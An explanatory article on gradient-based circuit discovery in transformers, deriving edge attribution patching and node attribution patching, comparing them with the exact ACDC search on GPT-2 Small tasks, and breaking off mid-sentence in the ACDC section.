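# Edge-level and node-level gradient attribution for finding circuits in transformers

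## Background: transformers as graphs of components and connections

Edge-level and node-level gradient attribution are methods for finding circuits in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Node-level attribution scores each component of the network, and edge-level attribution scores each connection between components. Both use gradients to estimate how much the model's output would change if a researcher overwrote the activity of that component or connection. Researchers can also measure the change directly by overwriting one component or connection at a time, as in the well-known search method automated circuit discovery (ACDC), but this is slower.

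These methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Much of the evidence on them comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers have already worked out by hand how it performs a few simple tasks and can check automatic methods against those results.

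### The residual stream

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (several hundred in a small model). The vector starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its position, and then goes through the layers. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP block processes each token's vector separately.

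A head or an MLP block reads the vector, computes an output of the same length and adds that output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

The usual description of attention hides how far this addition goes. It joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the result equals running each head alone and adding up the outputs. So the input to any component $v$ is a plain sum over the embedding and every earlier head and MLP block:

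$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their outputs don't appear in each other's sums. The MLP block runs after the heads in its layer, so its sum includes their outputs.

Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. GPT-2 rescales the vector each time a component reads it, and the scale depends on the whole sum, so a large change in one term also changes how strongly the component reads the others. The stream itself is not normalised, so it remains an exact sum until a component reads it.

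An attention head computes a query, keys and values from the stream. The query comes from the token where the head writes and encodes the information sought. That token and each earlier one also have a key, which is compared with the query to determine how much attention the token gets, and a value, which holds the content to copy. The head mixes the values according to these attention weights and applies a linear map to produce its output. Queries, keys and values are separate linear functions of the stream, so an earlier component can influence the head through any one of them.

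### Nodes, edges and circuits

These facts let researchers represent the model as a graph. Each node is an attention head, an MLP block, the input embedding or the output logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from and write to the residual stream, while the embedding only writes to it and the logits only read from it. An edge carries the output of one component (the source) through the residual stream to one input (the receiver) of a later component.

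Edges can skip layers. The output a head in layer 0 adds to the stream is still one term of the sum that layer 11 reads, so the edge between them is as direct as one between neighbouring layers. Elhage and colleagues describe such a link by its "virtual weights", the source's output matrix multiplied by the receiver's input matrix. The model never computes the link separately. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the software just keeps the running total, and the edges come from expanding that total into its separate terms.

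In this view, a circuit is a subgraph that connects the inputs to the logits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define it as the smallest subgraph whose behaviour on a task matches that of the whole model. Some researchers, such as Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, also want the subgraph to correspond to an algorithm that a person can understand.

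### The tasks

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

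A circuit study needs two versions of the prompt. The clean input is the sentence above, which elicits the behaviour. The corrupted input is a matched sentence in which the right answer differs or disappears. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. The choice of corrupted input matters because an experiment can detect only components whose output differs between the two prompts. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

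The study also needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. For IOI, the metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so this average corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

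Greater-Than is another task that recurs in the literature. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, and their metric is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones.

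Heimersheim and Janiak studied the Docstring task, in which a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. Their corrupted prompts replace argument names with random words, and their metric is the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among the wrong names.

### Patching a node and patching an edge

Exact patching of a node takes two runs. The researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output $z'_u$ of every component. Then the researcher runs the clean prompt, swaps the output of one component $u$ for its stored corrupted value, and lets the rest of the run continue. Every later component now reads a stream that contains the swapped output. The effect of the node is the change in the metric against an untouched clean run. (Some studies patch in the opposite direction, from clean into corrupted, and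 others overwrite with zeros or with an average. Wang and colleagues found zeros noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant.)

To patch an edge, the researcher leaves the source's output in the stream as it was and alters the sum at one receiver only:

$$x_v \leftarrow x_v + (z'_u - z_u)$$

The receiver computes its output from the altered sum and passes the change downstream. All other components still receive the clean output of $u$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) defines the importance of the edge as the absolute change in the metric under this intervention.

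One formula, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, covers any combination of patches. Give each edge $e$ a switch $i_e$, equal to 1 if the edge stays clean and 0 if the researcher corrupts it. The input to $v$ is then

$$x_v = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \big)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, which patches further upstream may already have changed. With every switch at 1 the model behaves as on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 as on the corrupted one. Switching off all the edges that leave one component amounts to patching that node, as *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post on an efficient implementation, notes. The effects of those edges, each measured alone, need not add up to the effect of the node, because the components in between respond non-linearly.

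The Greater-Than study shows the difference between patching a node and patching an edge. Hanna, Liu and Variengien wanted to know what MLP 10, in the second-to-last layer, contributes to the answer. Patching the whole node would also have changed the input to layer 11, so any drop in performance could have come from layer 11. They corrupted only the connection from MLP 10 to the logits and left layer 11's input unchanged. The remaining drop was due to MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits.

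### What an edge adds to a node

In the IOI circuit, the extra information concerns the kind of input as well as the receiver. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Corrupting the direct route from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from 0) to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so the team called them Name Mover Heads. Corrupting two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, which means they normally push against the right answer.

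The Name Movers have to attend to Mary rather than John, so some earlier component must direct their attention. To find it, the team corrupted the routes from each earlier head into the Name Movers' queries. The routes from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the strongest effects. When all four were corrupted at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team named these four heads the S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

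The S-Inhibition Heads in turn depend, mainly through their values, on heads that detect the repetition of "John". Routes into their queries had no significant direct effect. The information passed through the values is mostly a position. When the team patched the repetition-detecting heads with outputs that carried a different position for the first "John", the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept the position, it was less than 8% as large.

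Node patching could have found most of these heads, but not the connections that implement the algorithm of listing, striking out and copying. It would have shown that corrupting head 8.6 hurts the answer, and that corrupting a repetition-detecting head does too. It could not have shown whether 8.6 writes directly to the logits or acts through the Name Movers. Nor could it have shown that 8.6's output affects where the Name Movers attend, while the output of the repetition-detecting heads is content for 8.6 to copy.

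Wang and colleagues used path patching, a slightly broader intervention than edge patching. They counted a route from one head to another as direct even when it ran through MLP blocks, whereas an edge patch excludes those routes. Their results apply to single edges only to the extent that the MLP blocks in between contribute little.

### Counting nodes and edges

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. With the embedding and the logits that makes 158 nodes. For the edges, count the sources that each receiver can read. Before layer $l$ the stream holds the embedding and 13 outputs from each earlier layer, $1+13l$ terms in all. The 12 heads of the layer have three inputs each, so they account for $36(1+13l)$ edges. The MLP block also reads the 12 heads of its own layer, which gives it $13(l+1)$ sources. The logits read everything, which is 157 sources. The total is

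$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} 36(1+13l) + \sum_{l=0}^{11} 13(l+1) + 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$$

and this is the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov give. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model on which Mueller and colleagues test circuit-finding methods, has 32 layers of 32 heads. The same rule, again with three inputs per head, yields these numbers:

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
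| Nodes | 158 | 1,058 |
| Edges into attention heads | 31,320 | 1,574,400 |
| Edges into MLP blocks | 1,014 | 17,424 |
| Edges into the logits | 157 | 1,057 |
| All edges | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |

The larger model has about seven times as many nodes as the smaller one and 49 times as many edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Almost all edges end in a query, key or value.

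Head 7.3 is the source of 150 edges: 144 into the heads of layers 8 to 11, five into MLP blocks and one into the logits. It steers the three Name Movers through three of these edges, but a node-level score gives one number for all 150. When Mueller and colleagues compare circuit sizes, they count every edge that leaves a node the method selects. For Docstring, Conmy and colleagues count 464 edges if the circuit's eight heads keep all their connections, and 37 if only the connections that Heimersheim and Janiak thought important remain.

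Papers differ in what they count. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923 edges for GPT-2 Small, which is 432 more than the rule above gives, or three extra for each of the 144 heads. Their two-layer model with eight heads per layer also has three extra edges per head, since they report 305 edges and the rule gives 257. The extra edges are probably links inside each head, which their software lists as edges; according to *How To Do Patching Fast*, the underlying graph is equivalent. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) has 156 nodes and 10,296 edges for GPT-2 Small. One gets that edge count by leaving out the embedding and the logits, allowing only heads as receivers, and merging query, key and value.

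Larger differences arise when every token position gets its own copy of each node. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), the IOI graph then has on average about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million for Llama 3 8B. The exact number depends on prompt length. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) instead treats token states as nodes and attention heads as edges. Under this definition, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads processing 100 tokens has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. Some studies divide the model's components more finely, using single neurons as nodes.

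A circuit of "1% of the edges" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. The coarser graphs also lose information. In the Docstring model, head 1.4 attends to the tokens just before it at one position, and at another it finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that a graph with one node per head cannot separate these two roles.

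## Theory: how one gradient computation scores every edge

Measuring every edge of GPT-2 Small by exact patching takes 32,491 runs of the model for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates the results of all those runs from one gradient computation. Neel Nanda described the technique in *Attribution Patching* (2023), after working on it at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge of the graph and kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. They named this procedure edge attribution patching (EAP).

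Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, trace this approximation back to papers from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the parts that matter least. Hanna and colleagues point out that an existing method for scoring prompt tokens uses essentially the same formula.

### Estimating a patch from a slope

Take any activation in the model, such as the output of one attention head. Call its value on the clean prompt $a$ and its value on the corrupted prompt $a'$. If the researcher keeps the clean prompt and overwrites only this activation, the metric $m$ becomes a function of the value written in. Exact patching measures $m(a') - m(a)$. Taylor's theorem expands the patched metric around the clean value:

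$$m(a') = m(a) + (a'-a)^\top \nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a)$$

Here $\nabla m(a)$ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the metric in each coordinate of the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between $a$ and $a'$. Attribution patching drops the last term:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a'-a)^\top \nabla m(a)$$

For a single number this is slope times distance. The estimate is exact if the metric follows a straight line from $a$ to $a'$. Otherwise the error depends on the curvature and grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the method suits small changes best. (The error can be large even for single edges, as Syed and colleagues found on the Docstring task.)

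Attribution patching is fast because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every intermediate activation in a single backward pass through the layers. Attribution patching uses these gradients instead of the weight gradients used in training, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

Nanda patches in the opposite direction from EAP, copying clean values into the corrupted run. The formula is the same, except that the gradient comes from the corrupted run and the difference changes sign. The two versions estimate the effects of different interventions and can rank components differently.

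### The gradient of an edge

To apply the Taylor estimate to an edge patch, write $e_{uv}$ for the copy of the output $z_u$ that enters the sum at receiver $v$. The receiver's input is then

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} e_{uv}$$

and the patch changes $e_{uv}$ from $z_u$ to $z'_u$. The estimate needs the gradient of the metric with respect to $e_{uv}$. Adding a small amount to one coordinate of $e_{uv}$ adds exactly that amount to the same coordinate of $x_v$, so the derivative of $x_v$ with respect to $e_{uv}$ is the identity matrix. By the chain rule,

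$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_{uv}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $u$. All the edges into one receiver therefore share a gradient, and Syed and colleagues use this fact to show that a single backward pass is enough. With $\delta_u = z'_u - z_u$ for the change in the source's output and $g_v = \partial m / \partial x_v$ for the receiver's gradient, the EAP score is

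$$s_{uv} = \delta_u^\top g_v$$

The score estimates how much corrupting the edge would change the metric. If the metric is the logit difference, a negative score marks an edge that supports the right answer and a positive score marks one that works against it. The score is near zero if the source's output is nearly the same on both prompts, if the metric is insensitive to the receiver's input, or if the source's output changes in a direction the metric is insensitive to.

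The gradient $g_v$ must cover only the effect through receiver $v$, but many components read the same stream and ordinary backpropagation adds up their gradients. Nanda suggests picturing a separate copy of the stream for each receiver. Leaving aside a constant and layer normalisation, a head's query is a linear function $q = W_Q x_v$ of the stream, so the gradient through it is $W_Q^\top\, \partial m/\partial q$. The head's key and value have their own matrices and therefore their own gradients.

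All the scores now come from one matrix product. Stack the differences $\delta_u$ as the rows of a matrix $D$ and the gradients $g_v$ as the rows of a matrix $G$. Then

$$S = D\,G^\top$$

has the score $s_{uv}$ in row $u$ and column $v$. GPT-2 Small has 157 sources and 445 receivers (432 head inputs, 12 MLP blocks and the logits), and each vector has 768 coordinates. The product has 69,865 entries for each token position. Of these, 32,491 connect a source to a later receiver, and the researcher discards the rest.

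### The algorithm

For a set of prompt pairs whose tokens line up position by position, EAP works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output $z'_u$ of every source at every token position.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the outputs $z_u$ and compute the metric.
3. Run backpropagation from the metric and store the gradient $g_v$ of every receiver at every position.
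4. Multiply the differences by the gradients at each position $t$ and sum over positions: $s_{uv} = \sum_t \delta_{u,t}^\top\, g_{v,t}$.
5. Repeat for all prompt pairs and average, using either the signed scores or their absolute values.
6. Rank the edges by signed score or by magnitude.
7. Select $n$ edges, either the top $n$ of the ranking or the result of a greedy search.
8. Remove the edges that do not lie on a path from the input to the logits.

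Several of these steps involve a choice that can change the circuit. Summing over positions lets an effect at one token offset an opposite effect at another. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, describe a variant that skips this sum and gives each edge one score per position. (Mamba is a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, but its layers also add their outputs to a residual stream, so the same derivation applies.)

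Averaging scores over prompts raises a similar problem. If corrupting an edge raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average signed score is 0 and the average absolute score is 1. Syed and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, and Kramár and colleagues do the same for nodes so that opposite effects on different prompts do not cancel. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso average the signed scores.

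Whether to rank edges by signed score or by magnitude depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score when they want a circuit that performs the task well, and by magnitude when they want one that behaves like the full model, including the parts that hurt performance. (They subtract in the other order, clean minus corrupted, so that helpful edges have positive scores.) Hanna and colleagues always use magnitude. If an IOI circuit left out the heads that push against the right answer, it would outperform the full model.

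The top $n$ edges often include some that end at a component with no selected outgoing edges, or start at one with no selected incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues repeatedly delete such components and their edges until none remain, so the final circuit can have fewer than $n$ edges. The deletion does not harm the circuit's behaviour, because a component without incoming edges has an entirely corrupted input, and one without outgoing edges cannot affect the logits.

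Their greedy search avoids some of the waste. It starts with the logits as the only node. At each step it adds the unselected edge with the largest absolute score among those that end at a node in the circuit, along with that edge's source if it is new. After $n$ steps every node has a path to the logits, but some nodes may lack incoming edges, so the deletion step is still necessary. The search can also miss a strong edge if only weak connections lead from its receiver to the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues say that finding the best connected subgraph exactly is probably NP-hard. Mueller and colleagues found the simpler top-$n$ rule good enough for gradient scores.

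Ensign and Garriga-Alonso choose $n$ by binary search, looking for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, such as 85% accuracy on the task. The search is reliable only if accuracy rises with the number of edges, which is not guaranteed when some edges make the answer worse.

### How many passes the method needs

EAP, as Syed and colleagues define it, takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each prompt pair. The forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives $z'_u$. The forward pass on the clean prompt gives $z_u$ and the metric, and the backward pass through the same run gives the gradients. Nanda's version also takes three passes, but its backward pass goes through the corrupted run. In both versions, the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges.

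One forward and one backward pass suffice only if the replacement values are fixed or already stored. If the researcher replaces outputs with zeros, the difference is $-z_u$ and no corrupted run is needed. If the replacement is an average over many prompts, the researcher can compute it once and reuse it. Nanda, for example, estimates the effect of setting each attention weight to zero by multiplying the weight on a clean prompt by its gradient. This needs no corrupted prompt, but the scores then also reflect computation that a matched prompt would hold constant, such as recognizing that the next word should be a name. With matched corrupted prompts, every new pair needs its own corrupted run.

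### Node scores are sums of edge scores

Node attribution patching (NAP) applies the same estimate to a component's whole output. In the formula of Mueller and colleagues, the gradient at the source's output takes the place of the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$s_u = \delta_u^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u}$$

The node score and the edge scores are closely related. The output $z_u$ can influence the metric only by entering the inputs of later receivers, and it enters each of those sums unchanged. The chain rule therefore gives

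$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u} = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} g_v$$

This does not count any effect twice. Each $g_v$ covers everything that happens downstream of $v$, and each route from $u$ to the metric belongs to the one receiver that it enters first. Multiplying both sides by $\delta_u$ yields

$$s_u = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} s_{uv}$$

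A node's signed score equals the sum of the signed scores of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 Small, the NAP score of head 7.3 is the sum of the EAP scores of its 150 outgoing edges. This holds only if both methods take their gradients at the same point, so it fails if one uses the clean run and the other the corrupted run. It still holds after averaging over prompts. It also holds for integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points, provided both methods use the same points.

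For example, suppose a node's output has two coordinates and changes by $\delta_u = (2, -1)$ between the prompts. Three receivers take this output as input, with gradients $(0.5, 0.1)$ for A, $(-0.3, 0.3)$ for B and $(0.1, 0.1)$ for C. Each cell of the table is the product of one coordinate of $\delta_u$ and the matching coordinate of one gradient.

| | Receiver A | Receiver B | Receiver C | Row total |
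|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coordinate 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Edge score | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | **0.1** |

The three edge scores in the bottom row sum to the node score of 0.1. Computing the node score directly gives the same answer, because the three gradients add up to $(0.3, 0.5)$ and $2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

Researchers also use the row totals as scores. Mueller and colleagues run NAP on single neurons (single coordinates of a component's output) because a whole component would exceed the size limit of their smallest circuits. In the example, the neuron scores are 0.6 and −0.5. The node's total can be split among the coordinates of its output, which gives neuron scores, or among the components that read that output, which gives edge scores.

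Edge scores also add up at the receiving end. The scores of all the edges into a receiver, including the one from the embedding, sum to the score for patching the receiver's whole input, as Nanda notes:

$$\sum_{u \text{ before } v} s_{uv} = (x'_v - x_v)^\top g_v$$

Comparing an MLP block's incoming and outgoing edge scores provides a check on the approximation. Giving the block its corrupted input makes it produce its corrupted output, so patching the whole input has exactly the same effect as patching the whole output. The sum of the incoming edge scores and the sum of the outgoing edge scores both estimate that effect. Any gap between the two sums is approximation error from treating the block itself as linear.

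### What cancellation hides

In the example, corrupting the edge to A would raise the metric by about 0.9, and corrupting the edge to B would lower it by about the same amount. These effects nearly cancel, so the node's score is only 0.1. A ranking by node score would place this node below another whose only active edge scores 0.2, even though the first node has much stronger connections.

If the model were linear here, exact patching of the whole node would also give 0.1, so the gradient approximation is not what hides the two strong edges. The small score correctly measures the effect of changing the node's whole output. It is a poor guide to whether the node belongs in the circuit, because a circuit with only one of the two strong edges would behave quite differently.

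A node can affect the output through routes that oppose each other. In Nanda's edge scores for IOI, Name Mover Head 9.9 also feeds the queries of later heads that lower the correct name's logit. Its node score combines its direct effect on the logits with its effect through those heads.

Kramár and colleagues explain that cancellation also makes the gradient estimate sensitive to small errors. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.90 through a later layer, so the true total is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$. This is a tenth of the true value, and the node may drop out of the ranking.

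Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute scores, with a small correction for the pass that blocks the node's own layer. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 1.00. For a model with 12 layers, the GradDrop score is $(1.00 + 10 \times 0.01)/11 = 0.10$, ten times the plain estimate. It equals the true effect here only by coincidence. GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found less benefit when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair.

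Scoring edges separates routes that diverge at the source, but not routes that diverge later. The gradient $g_v$ of a receiver is a sum over everything downstream of that receiver, so an edge gets a low score if its receiver helps the answer through one component and hurts it through another.

Taking absolute values keeps opposite scores from cancelling, but it breaks the identity between nodes and edges. The absolute edge scores in the example sum to 1.9, against an absolute node score of 0.1. In general,

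$$|s_u| \le \sum_{v \text{ after } u} |s_{uv}|$$

with equality only if no two edges have opposite signs. A researcher who has stored only absolute edge scores therefore cannot recover the NAP ranking from them. Adding them up produces a different node score, one that measures how much influence leaves the node rather than its net effect.

### Why exact effects need not add up

The identity is a property of linear estimates. Exact effects do not obey it, because the components that receive a node's output can interact.

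Nanda illustrates the interaction with two logical cases. Suppose a metric $m$ depends on two signals $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the AND case, $m = ab$, so the metric is 1 only when both signals are 1. In the OR case, $m = a + b - ab$, so either signal is enough. The table gives the exact change in the metric for patches in both directions.

| | Corrupt one signal | Corrupt both | Restore one signal | Restore both |
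|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The two single effects do not add up to the joint effect in any of these cases. In the AND case, corrupting either signal destroys the behaviour, so the single effects sum to −2, but the joint effect is only −1. In the OR case, the single effects sum to 0, although corrupting both signals removes the behaviour.

Both formulas are linear in each signal when the other is held fixed, so the gradient gives each individual effect exactly, and approximation error plays no part in these results. Adding the effects can introduce error. If one node supplied both signals through two edges, EAP would score each edge correctly, but NAP, which equals the sum of the two edge scores, would give the node −2 instead of −1 in the AND case and 0 instead of −1 in the OR case. Nanda expects the linear approximation to hold better for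 edge patches than for node patches because an edge patch is a smaller intervention.

The same interactions also affect which circuit is chosen, even when the edge scores are correct. Each score describes the effect of removing one edge from an otherwise intact model, but extracting a circuit removes thousands of edges at once. Two redundant edges, as in the OR case, can both score zero, so both are removed and the behaviour disappears. Mueller and colleagues point out that exact patching has the same weakness when it scores edges one at a time. Recomputing the scores after each change to the circuit would help, but Nanda notes that each change alters the gradients and requires new passes.

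### Layer normalisation

When a receiver reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which is a linear step, and divides by a factor proportional to the length of the resulting vector. Ignoring the mean and constants, it turns $x$ into $x/\lVert x \rVert$. The derivative of this map is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top\right), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

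The term in brackets removes the component of any change along $x$ and keeps the perpendicular component. This is correct for very small changes, since lengthening a vector slightly does not alter its direction, but it can mislead for large ones. Suppose the clean input is $(5, 0)$ and the corrupted input is $(3, 4)$. Both have length 5, so the normalised vector changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, a difference of $(-0.4, 0.8)$. The derivative gives $(0, 0.8)$, which misses the change of $-0.4$ in the first coordinate.

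Nanda instead treats the length as a constant, so normalisation becomes division by a fixed number. In the example this predicts $(-2, 4)/5 = (-0.4, 0.8)$, which is exactly right because the two inputs have the same length. Kramár and colleagues think that clean and corrupted streams usually have similar lengths, and expect the fixed factor to work better for patches to the whole stream, but they did not test this. The fixed factor would be wrong for a model that uses changes in length in its computation.

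The choice matters little for most single edges. One component's output is usually a small part of the stream, and two unrelated vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the bracketed term removes almost nothing. The choice matters more for sources that make up a large share of the receiver's input, such as the embedding or the first MLP block in the early layers. Nanda's code for edge scores uses the fixed factor. The identity between node and edge scores holds under either treatment, as long as both scores use the same one.

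### When the gradient is zero

Attribution patching fails completely with one popular metric. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Conmy and colleagues recommend it for exact patching because it works for any task: the researcher compares the patched model's next-token probabilities $q$ with the unpatched model's probabilities $p$ and needs no list of right and wrong answers. The formula is

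$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are equal. On the clean run nothing has changed yet, so $q = p$ and the divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The derivative with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, which is zero for every token. Edges and nodes affect the metric only through the logits, so by the chain rule all their scores are zero on every prompt and can't be used to rank them.

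Exact patching avoids this problem because it measures how far the divergence rises from its minimum. That rise comes from the second-order term, which attribution patching drops. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using a task metric such as the logit difference, which has a nonzero gradient at the clean run.

A milder form of the problem can affect individual edges under any metric. Plotted against the score for a single key, an attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and near 1. Suppose the score falls from 6 on the clean prompt to −2 on the corrupted one, so that the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at the clean value is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.02, less than a fortieth of the true change. Hanna and colleagues address both problems with integrated gradients, which take the gradient at several inputs between the corrupted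 and the clean prompt. The KL divergence is not at its minimum at those inputs, and some of them are likely to fall on the steep part of the attention curve.

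## Exact search with ACDC, and what each method costs

Integrated gradients help where the gradient is close to zero, but each score still estimates the effect of changing one edge in an otherwise intact model. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), from Conmy and colleagues, measures effects by exact patching. It removes edges as it goes, so it tests later edges in a smaller graph. This takes up to one model run per edge.

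### The search

The researcher supplies a graph of the model, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. Let $H$ be the part of the graph remaining at some point in the search. To score $H$, the researcher runs the clean prompts with every edge outside $H$ set to its corrupted value. The score $D(H)$ is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of this patched run, averaged over the prompts. It is 0 for the full graph.

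1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the output of every component. Run it on the clean prompts and store the next-token probabilities.
2. Set $H$ to the full graph and start at its last node, the logits.
3. Pick an edge $e$ that enters this node. Switch it to its corrupted value, leave all earlier removals in place, and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Remove the edge for good if $D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau$. Otherwise keep it.
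5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other edges into the node.
6. Move one node back towards the input and do the same, until no nodes are left.

A component that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the logits, so the software can discard its incoming edges without running the model. A higher threshold removes more edges, so more components lose all their outgoing edges and the search is shorter.

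Under the condition in step 4, ACDC removes an edge at any threshold if doing so lowers $D$. If the researcher replaces the KL divergence with a task metric such as the logit difference, ACDC therefore removes every edge that works against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues also tried matching the model's own score instead of maximising it, but found this unstable. During one search on the indirect object task, the logit difference of the shrinking circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. With a target between those values, ACDC keeps an edge when the circuit is below the target and removes the same edge when it is above.

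### How the search differs from EAP

ACDC measures the effect of patching each edge with all earlier removals in place, while EAP estimates that effect in the intact model using a linear approximation. Exactly patching every edge, one at a time, measures effects as ACDC does, but in the intact model. Comparing its results with EAP's therefore isolates the error of the linear approximation, and comparing them with ACDC's isolates the influence of earlier removals.

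ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, which matters when two edges are redundant. EAP and one-at-a-time patching can discard both, but ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other, because removing that one too would have a large effect. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an MLP block that computes a logical OR, and ACDC kept exactly one of the two heads. The resulting circuit preserves the behaviour but is an incomplete description of the model, and which head it includes depends only on the order of the tests.

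### Order and threshold

The order in which ACDC tests edges can matter even when the edges aren't redundant. Near its minimum, the KL divergence $D$ grows roughly with the square of the total shift $d$ in the logits. Suppose that $D = d^2$ in suitable units, and that removing either of two equally important edges shifts the logits by 0.1. Removing one edge raises $D$ from 0 to 0.01, and removing the other as well raises it to 0.04, an increase of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.02, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

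If the second edge shifted the logits in the opposite direction, removing it would bring $D$ back to 0, and ACDC would drop it at any threshold. This may partly explain why Conmy and colleagues needed very small thresholds to recover heads that work against the right answer.

By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and within a layer it starts with the highest-numbered head. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary, but Conmy and colleagues got better circuits on one task by starting with the lowest-numbered head. In that task, a two-layer model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

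The threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total. Since $D$ starts at 0, its final value is the sum of all the changes that ACDC accepted:

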